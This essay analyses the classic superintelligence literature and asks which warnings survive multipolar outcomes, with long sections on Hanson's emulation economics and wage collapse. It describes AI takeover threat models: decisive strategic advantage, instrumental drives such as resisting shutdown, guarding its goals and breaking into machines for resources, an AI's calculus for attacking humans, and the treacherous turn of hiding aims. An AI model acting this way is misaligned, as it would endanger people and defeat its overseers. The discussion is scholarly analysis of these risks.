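# Multipolar outcomes in the classic superintelligence literature and whether its conclusions survive them

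## What the classic argument says and where the single victor enters

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Between 1994 and 2014, a small group of authors worked out what could happen if people built one, and later writers on catastrophic risk from AI adopted much of their vocabulary. The best-known version of their argument ends with a single AI that nobody can oppose, but the same authors also warned about worlds in which many digital minds compete. Only some of their warnings depend on a single winner, and identifying which ones requires going through the argument step by step.

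### The texts and their authors

The classic literature runs from a 1994 essay by the economist Robin Hanson, on an economy that can copy human minds, to Bostrom's book twenty years later. In between, Bostrom wrote a series of papers at the University of Oxford and reused their main ideas in the book. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that an AI could improve itself very rapidly, and Hanson disputed this in what is known as the Foom Debate. Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow at MIRI, asked when an AI would have reason to fight humans at all. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described what almost any advanced AI would try to do.

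The central idea predates these texts. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces it to I. J. Good. In 1965 Good proposed that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, and would then find further improvements and leave human intelligence far behind. He called this an intelligence explosion.

### Four terms

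*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a **singleton** as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that agents everywhere enforce on one another. It may contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does. A world with many AIs can therefore still be a singleton if one agency has supremacy over them.

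A **multipolar outcome** is a world after the arrival of advanced AI in which no single agent is in control.

A **decisive strategic advantage** is a lead large enough for its holder to take control of the world. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that how large a lead this takes depends on circumstances, since a technology sufficient for world domination in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. Historical parallels are contested. In the comments under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post in an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Joshua Fox proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as an example, where a few hundred men with superior technology defeated millions. Other participants replied that disease and local rebels were responsible for much of the Spanish success.

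An **emulation**, called an "upload" in older texts, is software that reproduces how a particular human brain works. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes one way to make one. Technicians freeze a brain, slice it and scan the slices. Image-processing software then reconstructs a map of the neurons, their connections and the strengths of those connections. A large enough computer runs the map, using models of how the basic elements behave. Emulations matter to multipolar outcomes because anyone with hardware could copy them. Bostrom thought their population might double in days or less.

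### The argument in outline

Chapters 4 to 8 of *Superintelligence* contain the main argument, which has five steps:

1. The takeoff, meaning the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, will probably be fast.
2. One project will then be far enough ahead to hold a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The project's AI will use the advantage to form a singleton.
4. The AI's final goals may be alien to human ones, because intelligence and goals can vary independently.
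5. Nearly any such goal gives the AI reason to take the resources that humans live on.

Bostrom concludes from these steps that humanity could easily and quickly become extinct. He presents this as a likely danger rather than a certainty, and he qualifies several of the steps with "probably" or "may".

### Fast takeoff

Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

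Optimization power, the numerator, is the skilled design effort that goes into the system. Recalcitrance, the denominator, is the system's resistance to further improvement. At what Bostrom calls the crossover, the AI itself begins to supply most of the effort. From then on, each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next one. Bostrom also expects recalcitrance to fall. He concludes that a fast takeoff (minutes to days) or a medium one (months to years) is likely, though he does not exclude a slow one that lasts decades. In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace called this one of the most controversial arguments in the book and said she did not think it held.

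Nothing about rivals enters at this stage. A fast takeoff could in principle happen to several projects at once.

### Takeoff time against the gap between projects

Whether there is one winner depends on the length of the takeoff, T, and the time by which the second project trails the first, L. If T is much shorter than L, the leader finishes before the follower has properly begun. If T is much longer than L, several projects are taking off at the same time and none is ever far enough ahead to subdue the rest. *The polarity problem draft* gives the same condition as a natural first thought, that we should expect a single dominant system if the first one gains power quickly compared with the lag before the second arrives.

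Suppose the second project trails by six months. If takeoff lasts one week, the leader has been superintelligent for almost half a year when its rival's takeoff starts. If takeoff lasts ten years, the rival is nine and a half years into its own takeoff when the leader finishes. If capability doubles every d months, a lag of L months makes the leader 2^(L/d) times as capable as its rival. A six-month lag therefore makes the leader 64 times as capable when capability doubles monthly, but only about 1.2 times as capable when it doubles every two years.

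The calculation leaves out the source of the improvement. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 7*, Grace observed that before the crossover most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast then. If so, a leader would pull away mainly after the crossover. Copying, theft of designs and staff who change employers would all shorten L further.

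A large lead over other AI projects does not by itself give a project a lead over the rest of the world. In the same discussion, participants considered an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Diego Caleiro thought this demanded too much, since a project that could overpower the main armies would not need half of the world economy. Paul Christiano answered that even a 10,000-fold rise would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that others would more likely confiscate a rich firm's assets than lose their own to it. He accepted that a very fast change in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

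In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) reported hearing several times that the picture of one AI from one project, exploding in intelligence all by itself, was very unrealistic. He argued that a slower takeoff could still produce a winner. His "soft" takeoff is still quick by historical standards, roughly the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, so a lag of a year or two would matter. Some months later he found an important flaw in one of his key arguments. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* describes the flaw and presents an improved version of the argument.

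### From advantage to singleton

The holder of a decisive advantage must still choose to use it. Fox suggested that the United States might have dominated the world had it attacked Soviet cities with its first few atomic bombs. Another participant doubted this, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing so much territory and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. A third, writing as Larks, drew on Bostrom's point about risk aversion to argue that a government facing even odds of world hegemony and its own destruction would probably decline the gamble. An AI with no aversion to risk and no moral rules against aggression might accept it, because winning would give it every resource it could ever reach in space.

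In the classic argument, the absence of rivals is first a conclusion and later a premise. The conclusion depends on how fast the takeoff is, how far ahead the leading project is, and whether the leader is willing to press its lead. Doubt about any of the three also applies to every later step that assumes the AI has no rivals.

### Orthogonality

The orthogonality thesis in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on which final goals it can have. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. So an agent could excel at all three and care only about calculating the decimals of pi.

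A natural objection is that a very intelligent agent would discover moral truths and act on them. Bostrom replies that the thesis could hold even if such truths exist and move everyone who fully understands them, because an agent might reason perfectly about means but lack whatever faculty that understanding requires.

The thesis concerns which agents are possible, not how likely engineers are to produce any particular goal, although Bostrom thinks a goal such as counting decimals is probably easier to build in than human values are. It also doesn't imply how many superintelligences there will be, since ten could each have a different alien goal. Competition might still affect which goals are common, because some goals lead their holders to multiply and others do not, but that claim about selection needs separate premises.

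### Instrumental convergence

The instrumental convergence thesis is meant to make some prediction possible even if an AI's goals can be anything. Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), argued that advanced AIs of any design will show certain drives, by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He illustrated them with a chess-playing robot in a talk of the same year, *AGI-08 Talk*. The robot has reason to resist being switched off, because it can't play chess when it is off. More computing power would improve its chess, so it has reason to acquire machines, by breaking into them if necessary. It would also protect its goal from alteration, because a future version with some other goal would neglect chess.

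Bostrom restated the idea without the psychological word "drive". He argued that some intermediate aims make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping final goals intact, improving cognition, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

The two authors treat rivals differently. Omohundro argues that competitors strengthen the tendencies. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This traveller wastes resources going in circles, and an adversary who notices this kind of inconsistency can exploit it for money. Other agents thus push each AI to pursue its goals more consistently. In the later *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro adds that taking resources early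 gives an agent a first-mover advantage in keeping others from using them, a motive that makes sense only where there are other agents.

Bostrom is more cautious. When he argues for perfecting technology and for unlimited acquisition of resources, he describes a superintelligent singleton, an agent with no significant intelligent rivals or opposition. An agent among equals may find the accessible resources already taken. It may even have reason to change its final goals. For example, it could adopt honouring agreements as a goal and let others verify the change, so that they will deal with it. He concedes that strategic considerations among several superintelligences are not fully understood and "may constitute important qualifications" to his examples.

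Shulman's qualification concerns violence in particular. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010), he argues that an AI which might defeat humanity, but cannot be confident of doing so, has less reason to try. One can write the comparison as follows, with p for the AI's chance of success:

p × value of winning + (1 − p) × value of losing > value of cooperating

The AI has reason to attack only if the inequality holds. With no rivals and no effective human resistance, p is close to 1 and the terms for losing become negligible. Powerful rivals could lower p or raise the value of cooperation. They could also raise p by joining the attack, or lower the value of cooperation if waiting meant that somebody else took the prize.

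The argument that an AI would want resources, then, does not assume a single victor. The singleton premise enters at the end, where it implies that the AI can seize everything without risk and that nobody can protect the people who depend on what it takes.

### How much of the book concerns many AIs

*Superintelligence* discusses multipolar worlds mainly in chapter 11 of its fifteen chapters, which takes up about a tenth of the text. The chapter's first part, "Of horses and men", covers wages, the income of capital owners, and population growth. The second part is about the lives of digital workers and whether evolution among them would preserve anything worth having. The last part discusses how a singleton might form after the transition to machine intelligence. Chapter 14 covers races between projects.

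Grace wrote in *Superintelligence 17* that the small space given to multipolar outcomes probably does not reflect a broader consensus that a singleton is more likely or more important. She named Hanson as perhaps the loudest advocate of the opposite view. Her view of the consensus is an informed reader's judgement rather than a survey finding. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, but "eventually" allows for a long multipolar period first.

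Grace also noted that a multipolar world is harder to predict because one must know how the agents interact, not just their goals and abilities, as with a singleton.

### Seven warnings and a test

The classic texts contain seven warnings that can be examined separately:

1. **Human labour loses its market value.** Wages fall to roughly the price of a machine substitute, which may be less than a human needs to live, as *Superintelligence 17* summarises Bostrom's chapter.
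2. **Digital workers live at subsistence.** Emulations that copy themselves freely outgrow any economy, and average income falls until it barely covers the cost of running them, according to Bostrom.
3. **What people value is selected away.** Consciousness, play and love may not pay their way in competition.
4. **Humans are dispossessed or killed.** This is the conclusion of the main argument.
5. **AIs hide their aims until resistance fails.** Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.
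6. **Competition erodes caution.** Developers who fear coming second cut back on safety.
7. **One authority's values become permanent.** Surveillance and mind control could make a singleton "perpetually stable", in Bostrom's phrase.

We can test each warning by removing the premise "no rivals" from the case for it and checking what else the conclusion needs. The case for extinction plainly relies on this premise, since three of the main argument's five steps serve to establish it. Bostrom never relied on it for falling wages and subsistence incomes. His wage argument instead assumes cheap substitutes for human workers, rapid introduction, little regulation and strong protection of property. The last assumption is in tension with the main argument, in which an AI takes whatever it can use.

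"No rivals" also combines the claim that no other AI is a match for the leader with the claim that humans cannot resist effectively. In a world with a hundred evenly matched AIs, the first claim is false but the second could still be true, so each warning also needs an account of what the other ninety-nine would do about the humans.

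## Robin Hanson's economy of copied minds and what it does to human income

The warning about wages is the oldest in the classic literature. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen to an ordinary competitive economy if people could copy a trained worker. He assumed that engineers would learn to model brain cells and their connections before anyone understood intelligence well enough to program it. Human skill would therefore still be scarce when emulations arrived, and investors could make a lot of money by supplying more of it.

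### How copying lowers wages

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who exists as an emulation and has no particular wish for more people like herself. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The copy will get neither her possessions nor her job, so it has to support itself. She agrees if she expects it to earn enough for a life worth living. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy can even borrow the price of its computer and body and repay the loan out of its wages. It needs no childhood or law school, so it can start work at once.

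The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Each one adds a lawyer and pushes lawyers' pay down a little, and copying continues until pay reaches the lowest income at which she would still agree to be copied. Wages would fall even if most emulations refused to copy themselves, because Hanson's argument requires only a few willing ones, enough that they cannot collude to keep pay up. In the end there are more lawyers than ever, but many of the earlier ones have lost their work, and a large fraction of the profession are copies of one person.

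Hanson doubted that people's values would keep wages from falling to bare subsistence. Few people today would accept a life at the edge of survival, but the emulations who did would multiply. Lenders would also seek them out as the best credit risks, so he expected the willingness to work for very little to spread quickly. Economists call the result Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, meaning that population grows until the typical worker earns only enough to stay alive or, for software, to stay switched on. Hanson thought economic growth had outpaced human birth rates for the time being but could not outpace factories that produce workers as fast as they produce computers.

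Hanson also listed several factors that would slow, but not prevent, the displacement of human workers. Emulations without good bodies would threaten programmers sooner than janitors. Copies of one person think alike, which is a handicap in creative trades. And people learn most of a job by working beside those who already do it, so emulations would at first have to learn at human speed.

Hanson later worked out the emulation economy in much more detail. *Superintelligence 18*, a later post in Grace's reading group, mentions questions such as how fast a company's employees would run, how large cities would be and whether people would spend time with their own copies. Hanson was then writing a book on the subject, published in 2016 as *The Age of Em*.

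### An example with numbers

Suppose 10,000 human lawyers earn $60,000 a year each, and a human needs $12,000 a year to live. Hardware that runs an emulation at human speed rents for $2,000 a year, including electricity. Suppose also that pay halves whenever the number of lawyers quadruples.

| Lawyers at work | Annual wage | Total pay of the profession |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $60,000 | $0.6 billion |
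| 250,000 | $12,000 | $3 billion |
| 9,000,000 | $2,000 | $18 billion |

The first copy earns almost $58,000 more than its hardware costs to rent. When there are 250,000 lawyers, a human lawyer earns just enough to live, but a new copy still earns $10,000 more than its rent, so copying continues until there are nine million lawyers and the wage equals the rent. A single emulation can produce that many copies in a little over 23 doublings.

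A human lawyer then earns $10,000 a year less than the $12,000 needed for subsistence, although the profession as a whole earns thirty times what it did before. The amount a human needs does not affect the wage. If the rent later drops to $1,000, the wage does too.

### Complements first, substitutes later

If machines lower wages in this way, one might ask why two centuries of machinery have raised them. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, built a growth model that produces both effects. It covers any machine that can do a worker's job, whether engineers copied it from a brain or programmed it. Total output is

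Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Hanson lets them sum to less than one, so doubling every input less than doubles output. Labour combines human workers, H, with machines intelligent enough to replace them, U:

L = H + U

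In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which here is αY/L. Investors will pay for a machine worker only if it earns enough. They need interest on the purchase price P, at rate I, and compensation for the fall in the machine's value as newer ones get cheaper, at rate d. Each machine must therefore earn

(I + d) × P

a year. At 5% interest, and with prices halving every two years, a $5,000 computer has to earn about $2,000 a year, which is the rent in the lawyers' example.

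While computers are expensive, a human works for less than a machine worker would have to earn, so U is zero. Ordinary computers make human workers more productive, and wages rise with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine workers until the last one only just pays for itself:

wage = αY/L = (I + d) × P

With steady interest rates, wages then follow computer prices down.

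Hanson derived the growth rate of output in both phases. With g_A and g_H for the growth of technology and of the human population, it is

g_Y = (g_A + h·g_H + m·d) ÷ (1 − β − m)

Before machine workers exist, h = α and m = γ. Afterwards investors can buy machine labour, so h falls to zero and m rises to α + γ. Hanson chose α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with population growing at 1.5% a year, technology at 1%, and computer prices halving every two years. Output then grows at 4.3% a year before the change and at 45% after it, doubling every 18 months. Wages rise by about 2.8% a year before the change and halve every two years after it. They fall because the workforce more than doubles each year, which is faster than output grows, so output per worker drops.

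The model is deliberately simple, assuming that factories produce new capital instantly, nothing wears out, and technology improves at a rate that the rest of the economy does not affect. Hanson defended the model's fast growth by citing his own projection of historical trends, whose median forecast was that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. World output still grows by only a few per cent a year, so the forecast was at best too early. The wage mechanism does not depend on that date, because it begins whenever machines can replace workers at a lower cost.

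Hanson made two changes to the model that matter for human workers. The first ranks jobs by how much better humans are at them than computers. Computers do every job up to a border, and humans do the rest. The human wage equals a computer's earnings multiplied by the human advantage at the border. As computers get cheaper, the border moves into jobs where humans have a larger advantage, which can offset the effect of falling computer prices on wages. If the human advantage has a ceiling, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices, but they can keep rising if the advantage has no ceiling and grows quickly enough from job to job.

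Computers could move along the line quickly. In one of Hanson's examples, the human advantage is three times as large at the 75th percentile of jobs as at the 25th. Computers then go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years if their price halves every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year.

The other change adds services that only a human can provide, perhaps because customers see status in a human servant. If such work keeps an exponent of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and human wages rise with it. Human pay is then only a twentieth of output, but the economy grows so fast that this share soon exceeds what workers earned before. The prediction of falling wages therefore depends heavily on whether machines can replace all human work or only nearly all of it.

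### Horses and their owners

Bostrom used Hanson's work in "Of horses and men". Ploughs and carriages made horses more productive, but tractors and cars then replaced them, and owners sold many to meatpackers. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. *Superintelligence* also says the number later recovered to just under 10 million because richer Americans took up riding for pleasure. Bostrom thought that very rich humans might likewise pay a premium for goods made by other humans and for human performances.

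The economist Wassily Leontief made the same comparison in the early 1980s, but so far machines have not displaced workers as they did horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* recalls that American unemployment passed 10% in 1982 after rising from one business cycle to the next. It has generally stayed far below that level since, and median real wages have not fallen as Leontief feared. Horses also seemed secure in 1910, when farms, cities and armies still depended on them after decades of rapid technical progress, but their number in the United States fell by 85% over the next fifty years. Workers' good record since 1982 comes from a period when no machine could do most of what a person does.

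The economist Tyler Cowen, in remarks Grace quotes in *Superintelligence 17*, says that smart machines will always complement people but will change which people they complement. A doctor's work could shift towards persuasion, motivation and friendship. People who are good at working with machines will become extremely wealthy and will employ others as something like personal servants, who will also earn a fair amount. Grace suspected that his view was less different than it sounds. Hanson's equations support her, because an economy in which the rich pay for human company matches the version of his model with human-only services, in which wages rise. Cowen and Hanson differ about how much of that demand would remain once a machine could be a convincing friend or coach.

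Unlike horses, humans own capital. Bostrom starts from the rough historical pattern in which workers receive 70% of world income and owners of capital receive 30%. If AI counts as capital and can do all work, nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. If world income also grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, their income rises from 30 to almost 1,000. Humanity would then be much richer despite earning almost no wages, provided humans still own the capital.

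This income might be distributed unevenly. Bostrom notes that about 30% of people in affluent Denmark and Sweden report negative wealth, so they would have no wealth to grow. Some could draw on partly funded pension schemes, and others on charity. Unlike horses, humans can also organise politically, and a government could tax capital. Bostrom thought that after such growth even a single country could pay every human in the world a generous living wage, at a proportional cost no greater than what many countries now spend on foreign aid.

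### Why a common pool fails

Bostrom's calculation assumes a fixed number of recipients. Suppose a fund divides $100 million a year equally among 1,000 individuals, giving each $100,000, and one of them is an emulation free to copy itself. After twenty doublings, it has become 1,048,576 individuals. Every claimant, human or copy, now gets about $95 a year, and 99.9% of the fund goes to the emulation and its copies. If running a copy costs less than $95 a year, the copying can continue.

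The humans in this example lose their support without any theft, because each new claimant reduces everyone else's share of the fund and costs its creator nothing. Private property gives partial protection. Bostrom imagines clans that own different amounts and choose their own birth rates. A clan that multiplies without limit becomes poor, but one whose numbers grow more slowly than its capital can become richer per member. Continual redistribution from slow-growing clans to fast-growing ones would bring all of them closer to subsistence.

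One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 18* proposed preserving public support by giving each family of copies, however large, a single vote and a single basic income, so that anyone who makes a copy has to provide for it. Others pointed out that a copy may change until it is plainly a separate person with a claim of its own, and that families that devote little to work would have to defend their share against more productive rivals. The rule stops the fund from collapsing, but it needs an authority strong enough to enforce it on everyone.

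### Low wages and poor humans

The argument so far supports the claim that human wages could fall below what a human needs to live. Human poverty is a separate claim, because

human income = wages + income from capital + transfers

and copying directly removes only the wages. To reach poverty one must add that most humans own little capital, or lose what they have, or become too numerous for it, and that nobody supports them.

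Suppose a person needs $12,000 a year and receives $3,000 from investments. If that income keeps pace with Hanson's 45% growth, it passes $12,000 in about three years, but the person has to survive until then without selling the investments. Someone who starts with no investments doesn't benefit from the growth, however long it lasts.

Hanson's 1994 essay ends by advising readers to diversify, buy shares and real estate, and look for ways to exchange a fraction of their future wages for other assets. If emulations pay much of their wages to lenders, and ordinary people own shares in the lenders, then most people get richer without working. Hanson expected that many people would fail to diversify and would later ask politicians for rescue. He preferred taxing emulations and their copies to banning them, though he noted that if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to pay the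 relatively rich.

Some readers found this far too relaxed. The bioethicist James Hughes called the scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in a 2004 book, and he and Hanson then debated it by email. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, Hanson and Hughes (2007) agreed that most humans would lose their jobs but disagreed about the remedy. Hughes wanted a guaranteed basic income and strong regulation to slow the transition, because he thought most people had little reason to trust that they would benefit from a boom in share prices. Hanson had argued in the essay that delay would make the change more sudden and less equal, since computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime.

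In the debate, Hanson also asked who would count as poor. A copy in the lawyers' example can live on the $2,000 it earns, while a human cannot live on $9,000 a year from savings. The copies are poorest per head, but a lineage of nine million of them may be very rich in total. He added that nobody could keep emulation wages far above hardware cost without preventing most emulations from existing, which would require harsher population control than China's. However, Hughes's case for a basic income does not depend on high emulation wages, because it concerns the need for humans to have an income that does not depend on their labour, which by Hanson's own account would be worth little.

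In Bostrom's bleak long-run picture, most humans might be idle rentiers living on meagre savings, perhaps taking drugs to stunt their growth and reduce their living costs. Grace doubted this in *Superintelligence 18*. By Bostrom's own account, she wrote, humans would do quite well if they have some investments, do not lose too much property to theft or clever manoeuvring, and do not multiply too much. None of these risks seemed very large to her. They disagree partly because Bostrom is describing a state that human population growth might bring about over many generations. A rentier with growing capital and two children may never experience it.

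After a conversation that brought him and Hanson close to full agreement, the economist Bryan Caplan summarized their shared view in *What the Future Holds* as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots." Julian Simon was an economist who argued that a growing population makes people richer. In Caplan's version, wages fall to subsistence for humans and robots alike. Robots have only their wages, but humans also own land, capital and vast numbers of robots, so they consume far more than their wages.

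Caplan's slogan holds only if humans keep that property, and whether they do depends on power as much as economics. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) objects that landed aristocracies once owned nearly everything but declined within one or two centuries of industrialisation.

Even without expropriation, humans could end up with a small share of all wealth. Bostrom suspected that machines would invest more skilfully than humans, unless humans could hand their savings to AI managers that reliably served them. If human and machine wealth start equal and grow at 20% and 45% a year respectively, humans are about six times as rich after ten years, but their share of the total falls from half to about 13%.

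### Copyable AI that is not a copied brain

Nobody has built a working emulation of a human brain, but companies train AI systems by other means and run as many copies as their hardware allows. Some of Hanson's 1994 argument does not apply to these systems, because an owner of AI software does not need to find a lawyer willing to be copied or wait for selection to favour workers who accept low pay. His growth model already allows for this difference, since investors can recover their money just as well from machines they own as from machines that repay debts.

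Because an emulation copies a person's mind, it can do whatever that person could do, but a trained AI may be excellent at one task and useless at another. The version of Hanson's model with a moving border between human and computer jobs therefore fits trained AI better than the story of the lawyer does.

Matthew Barnett sets the brain aside entirely in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as technology that can substitute for human workers in all tasks, including any new ones the economy creates. His equations resemble Hanson's:

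Y = A · L^a · K^b

wage = a · A · L^(a−1) · K^b

Because a is less than one, adding workers lowers the wage unless capital or technology keeps up. Barnett thinks capital might lag at first, because the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge task.

He regards this short-run argument as incomplete, because AGI could also build railways and do research. In his main argument, he therefore assumes that labour and capital grow together while some other essential input, such as land or energy, stays fixed. Then a + b is less than one, and doubling both multiplies the wage by 2^(a+b−1). With a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, each doubling lowers the wage by about 7%, and ten doublings halve it.

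Better technology can cancel these losses, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years, but he does not expect it to do so forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When innovation slows, scarcity of land and energy pushes wages down to the cost of the cheapest worker. If all workers are human, wages cannot stay below the cost of food, because workers who cannot eat die and the shortage of labour raises wages again. With AGI, more copies fill that shortage, so wages can fall to the cost of the copies' energy.

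Cowen and others appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade when each specialises in what it gives up the least to produce, even if one of them is better at everything. Barnett accepts the principle but denies that it protects wages. It implies that humans can find some work worth doing, but that work may pay very little, as it does for the human lawyer in the earlier example, who earns $2,000 a year.

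Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These figures are his guesses rather than results of the equations, and in making them he allows for regulation that protects workers, customers who prefer humans, and reluctance to trust AGI with management. He is broadly optimistic about human welfare because he expects people to live on investments, state support and charity.

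One can object that AI is a kind of machine, so economists should treat it as extra capital, which has historically raised wages. The label matters less than whether the machines need people. Suppose investors can use capital either alongside human workers or in fully automated production:

Y = A_h · L^α · K_h^(1−α) + A_r · K_r

K_h is the capital that people work with, K_r is the capital that runs by itself, and A_h and A_r measure the productivity of each sector. Investors move capital between the two sectors until both earn the same return. As A_r rises, they move equipment away from human workers, and the wage stays constant only if A_h grows at 1 − α times the rate of A_r. With the usual value of one third for 1 − α, if automated production improves by 10% a year, human-assisted production has to improve by 3.3% a year to hold wages steady. If it improves by only 2%, wages fall by about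 2% a year, even though the calculation treats AI as capital.

Recent papers express the same choice through the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when relative prices change. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) treats AGI labour as a complement to human labour when this elasticity is below one and as a complete replacement when it is infinite. Above one, human wages fall relative to AGI wages, which is a much weaker result than Barnett's. In the simplest production function of this type, with constant returns and one elasticity for all inputs, extra AGI labour never lowers the human wage in absolute terms. The wage falls in absolute terms only if the model also includes, as Hanson's and Barnett's do, a close substitute for human labour that competes with it for something scarce.

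In *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025), human wages rise while AGI complements workers, then stagnate or collapse. But more AGI labour always raises the human wage in the paper's wage equation, so the collapse depends on a further assumption that firms start replacing people with AGI. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) focuses on when firms would do that. It distinguishes the share of tasks that AGI can technically perform from the moment when its cost per task falls to the wage. Until then, firms have no financial reason to replace workers, even in tasks that AGI can do.

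Historical evidence gives some support to those who expect slow change. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that concentrated ownership produces large income inequality only if capital earns a large share of income, and in developed countries that share has fluctuated between 20% and 40%. Brian Albrecht replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates find firms do not easily substitute equipment for workers. This is good evidence about machines that need operators, but weaker evidence about AI that could also do the operator's job.

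Cowen has questioned whether AGI is a definite enough idea to reason from. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), a talk at Google DeepMind, he accepted the prospect of very powerful AI but described progress as a continuum with no single point at which AGI arrives. That is a fair criticism of any forecast that dates the fall in wages from the invention of AGI, but it does not affect Hanson's model, in which computers take over jobs gradually as they get cheaper.

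Hanson and Barnett both assume competition, and the price of AI labour depends on it. Hanson noted in 1994 that sellers of trained emulations might charge well above running cost to recover the expense of training. If one company controlled the only AI lawyer and charged $15,000 a year for it, a human lawyer could still earn about $15,000, enough to live on. If several companies sold equally good AI lawyers, they would undercut one another until the price approached the $2,000 rent. Human wages may therefore fall further with many competing AI suppliers than with one.

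## Nick Bostrom's argument that competition can eliminate what people value

An emulation that earns only enough to rent its hardware could still enjoy its work, its friends and its jokes. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom asked whether competition would eventually remove that enjoyment too. He described worlds that grow steadily richer and more complex until little in them is worth having. The cause is competition that no authority is strong enough to restrain, rather than a takeover by a single AI. Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, although in the main argument of *Superintelligence* a singleton is what makes the disaster complete.

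Bostrom argued against what he called the Panglossian view, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. This view holds that because evolution has produced minds, language and science, we can trust it to keep going in a good direction. Bostrom's first objection was that the record so far may be luck. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, every creature able to wonder about its origins would still look back on an unbroken history of success. His second objection, which most of the paper develops, was that a good trend can end when conditions change.

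Bostrom wrote that we have no strong reason either for or against assuming that competition leads to such outcomes by default. He claimed that if it does, only a singleton could prevent them.

### Two prosperous worlds with little of value in them

The first world begins with emulations. Engineers gradually learn to separate a mind into modules and to connect modules taken from different minds. One company then sells arithmetic and another sells fluent speech, and an emulation that buys these services no longer needs the corresponding parts of itself. Some emulations still do their own arithmetic, as people today grow their own vegetables, but they are less efficient and lose out to competitors. Eventually, emulations hire executive modules to make even their personal decisions.

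Bostrom called these emulations mindless outsourcers, because what remains may be a network of specialised programs with no conscious mind. He compared such networks to corporations and states, which most people value only for what they do for the conscious beings inside them. A network with no conscious beings inside would lack that value, however intelligent it was. He did not object to machines replacing biological humans as such, since he thought a conscious mind matters equally whether it runs on neurons or silicon.

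This scenario needs two uncertain premises. One is that the most efficient way to divide up mental work differs from the way a human mind does it. Bostrom conceded that a mathematics module may have to fit a particular language module so closely that only whole minds work well. He replied that human minds may be the best design only for brains, which cannot copy their parts or exchange them at high bandwidth. The other premise is that the resulting networks would lack consciousness, which nobody knows how to establish. If every system that plans and learns well enough is conscious, outsourcing would still produce conscious minds, though strange ones.

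The second world, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", could arise even if workers remain conscious. They may feel as much as people do now but spend all their time on dull, repetitive tasks that raise output by a tiny fraction. Humour, love, games, art and friendship helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not help an emulation pay its rent.

### Why present habits are weak evidence

Bostrom held that the abundance of art and leisure in rich societies today does not refute the argument, because humanity is in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that people's desires have not adapted to their present surroundings. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could. Most men do not, because evolution gave people a desire for sex and an attachment to children rather than an interest in reproduction as such.

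If technology and society stopped changing, selection would probably close this gap by favoring groups that have many children. The Hutterites, a Protestant community that opposes birth control, averaged nine children per woman in the study Bostrom cites. Human generations are long, so such differences take centuries to change a population, but emulations that like making copies of themselves could outnumber the rest very quickly.

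The disequilibrium cannot explain all apparently useless behaviour, since people already danced and told jokes in the Pleistocene. Biologists explain much of this behaviour as display that is hard to fake. A peacock's tail is a reliable sign of health because a sick bird could not grow one, and a witty or generous person may likewise be showing off abilities that are hard to observe directly. Future minds might therefore keep art and play to advertise their quality.

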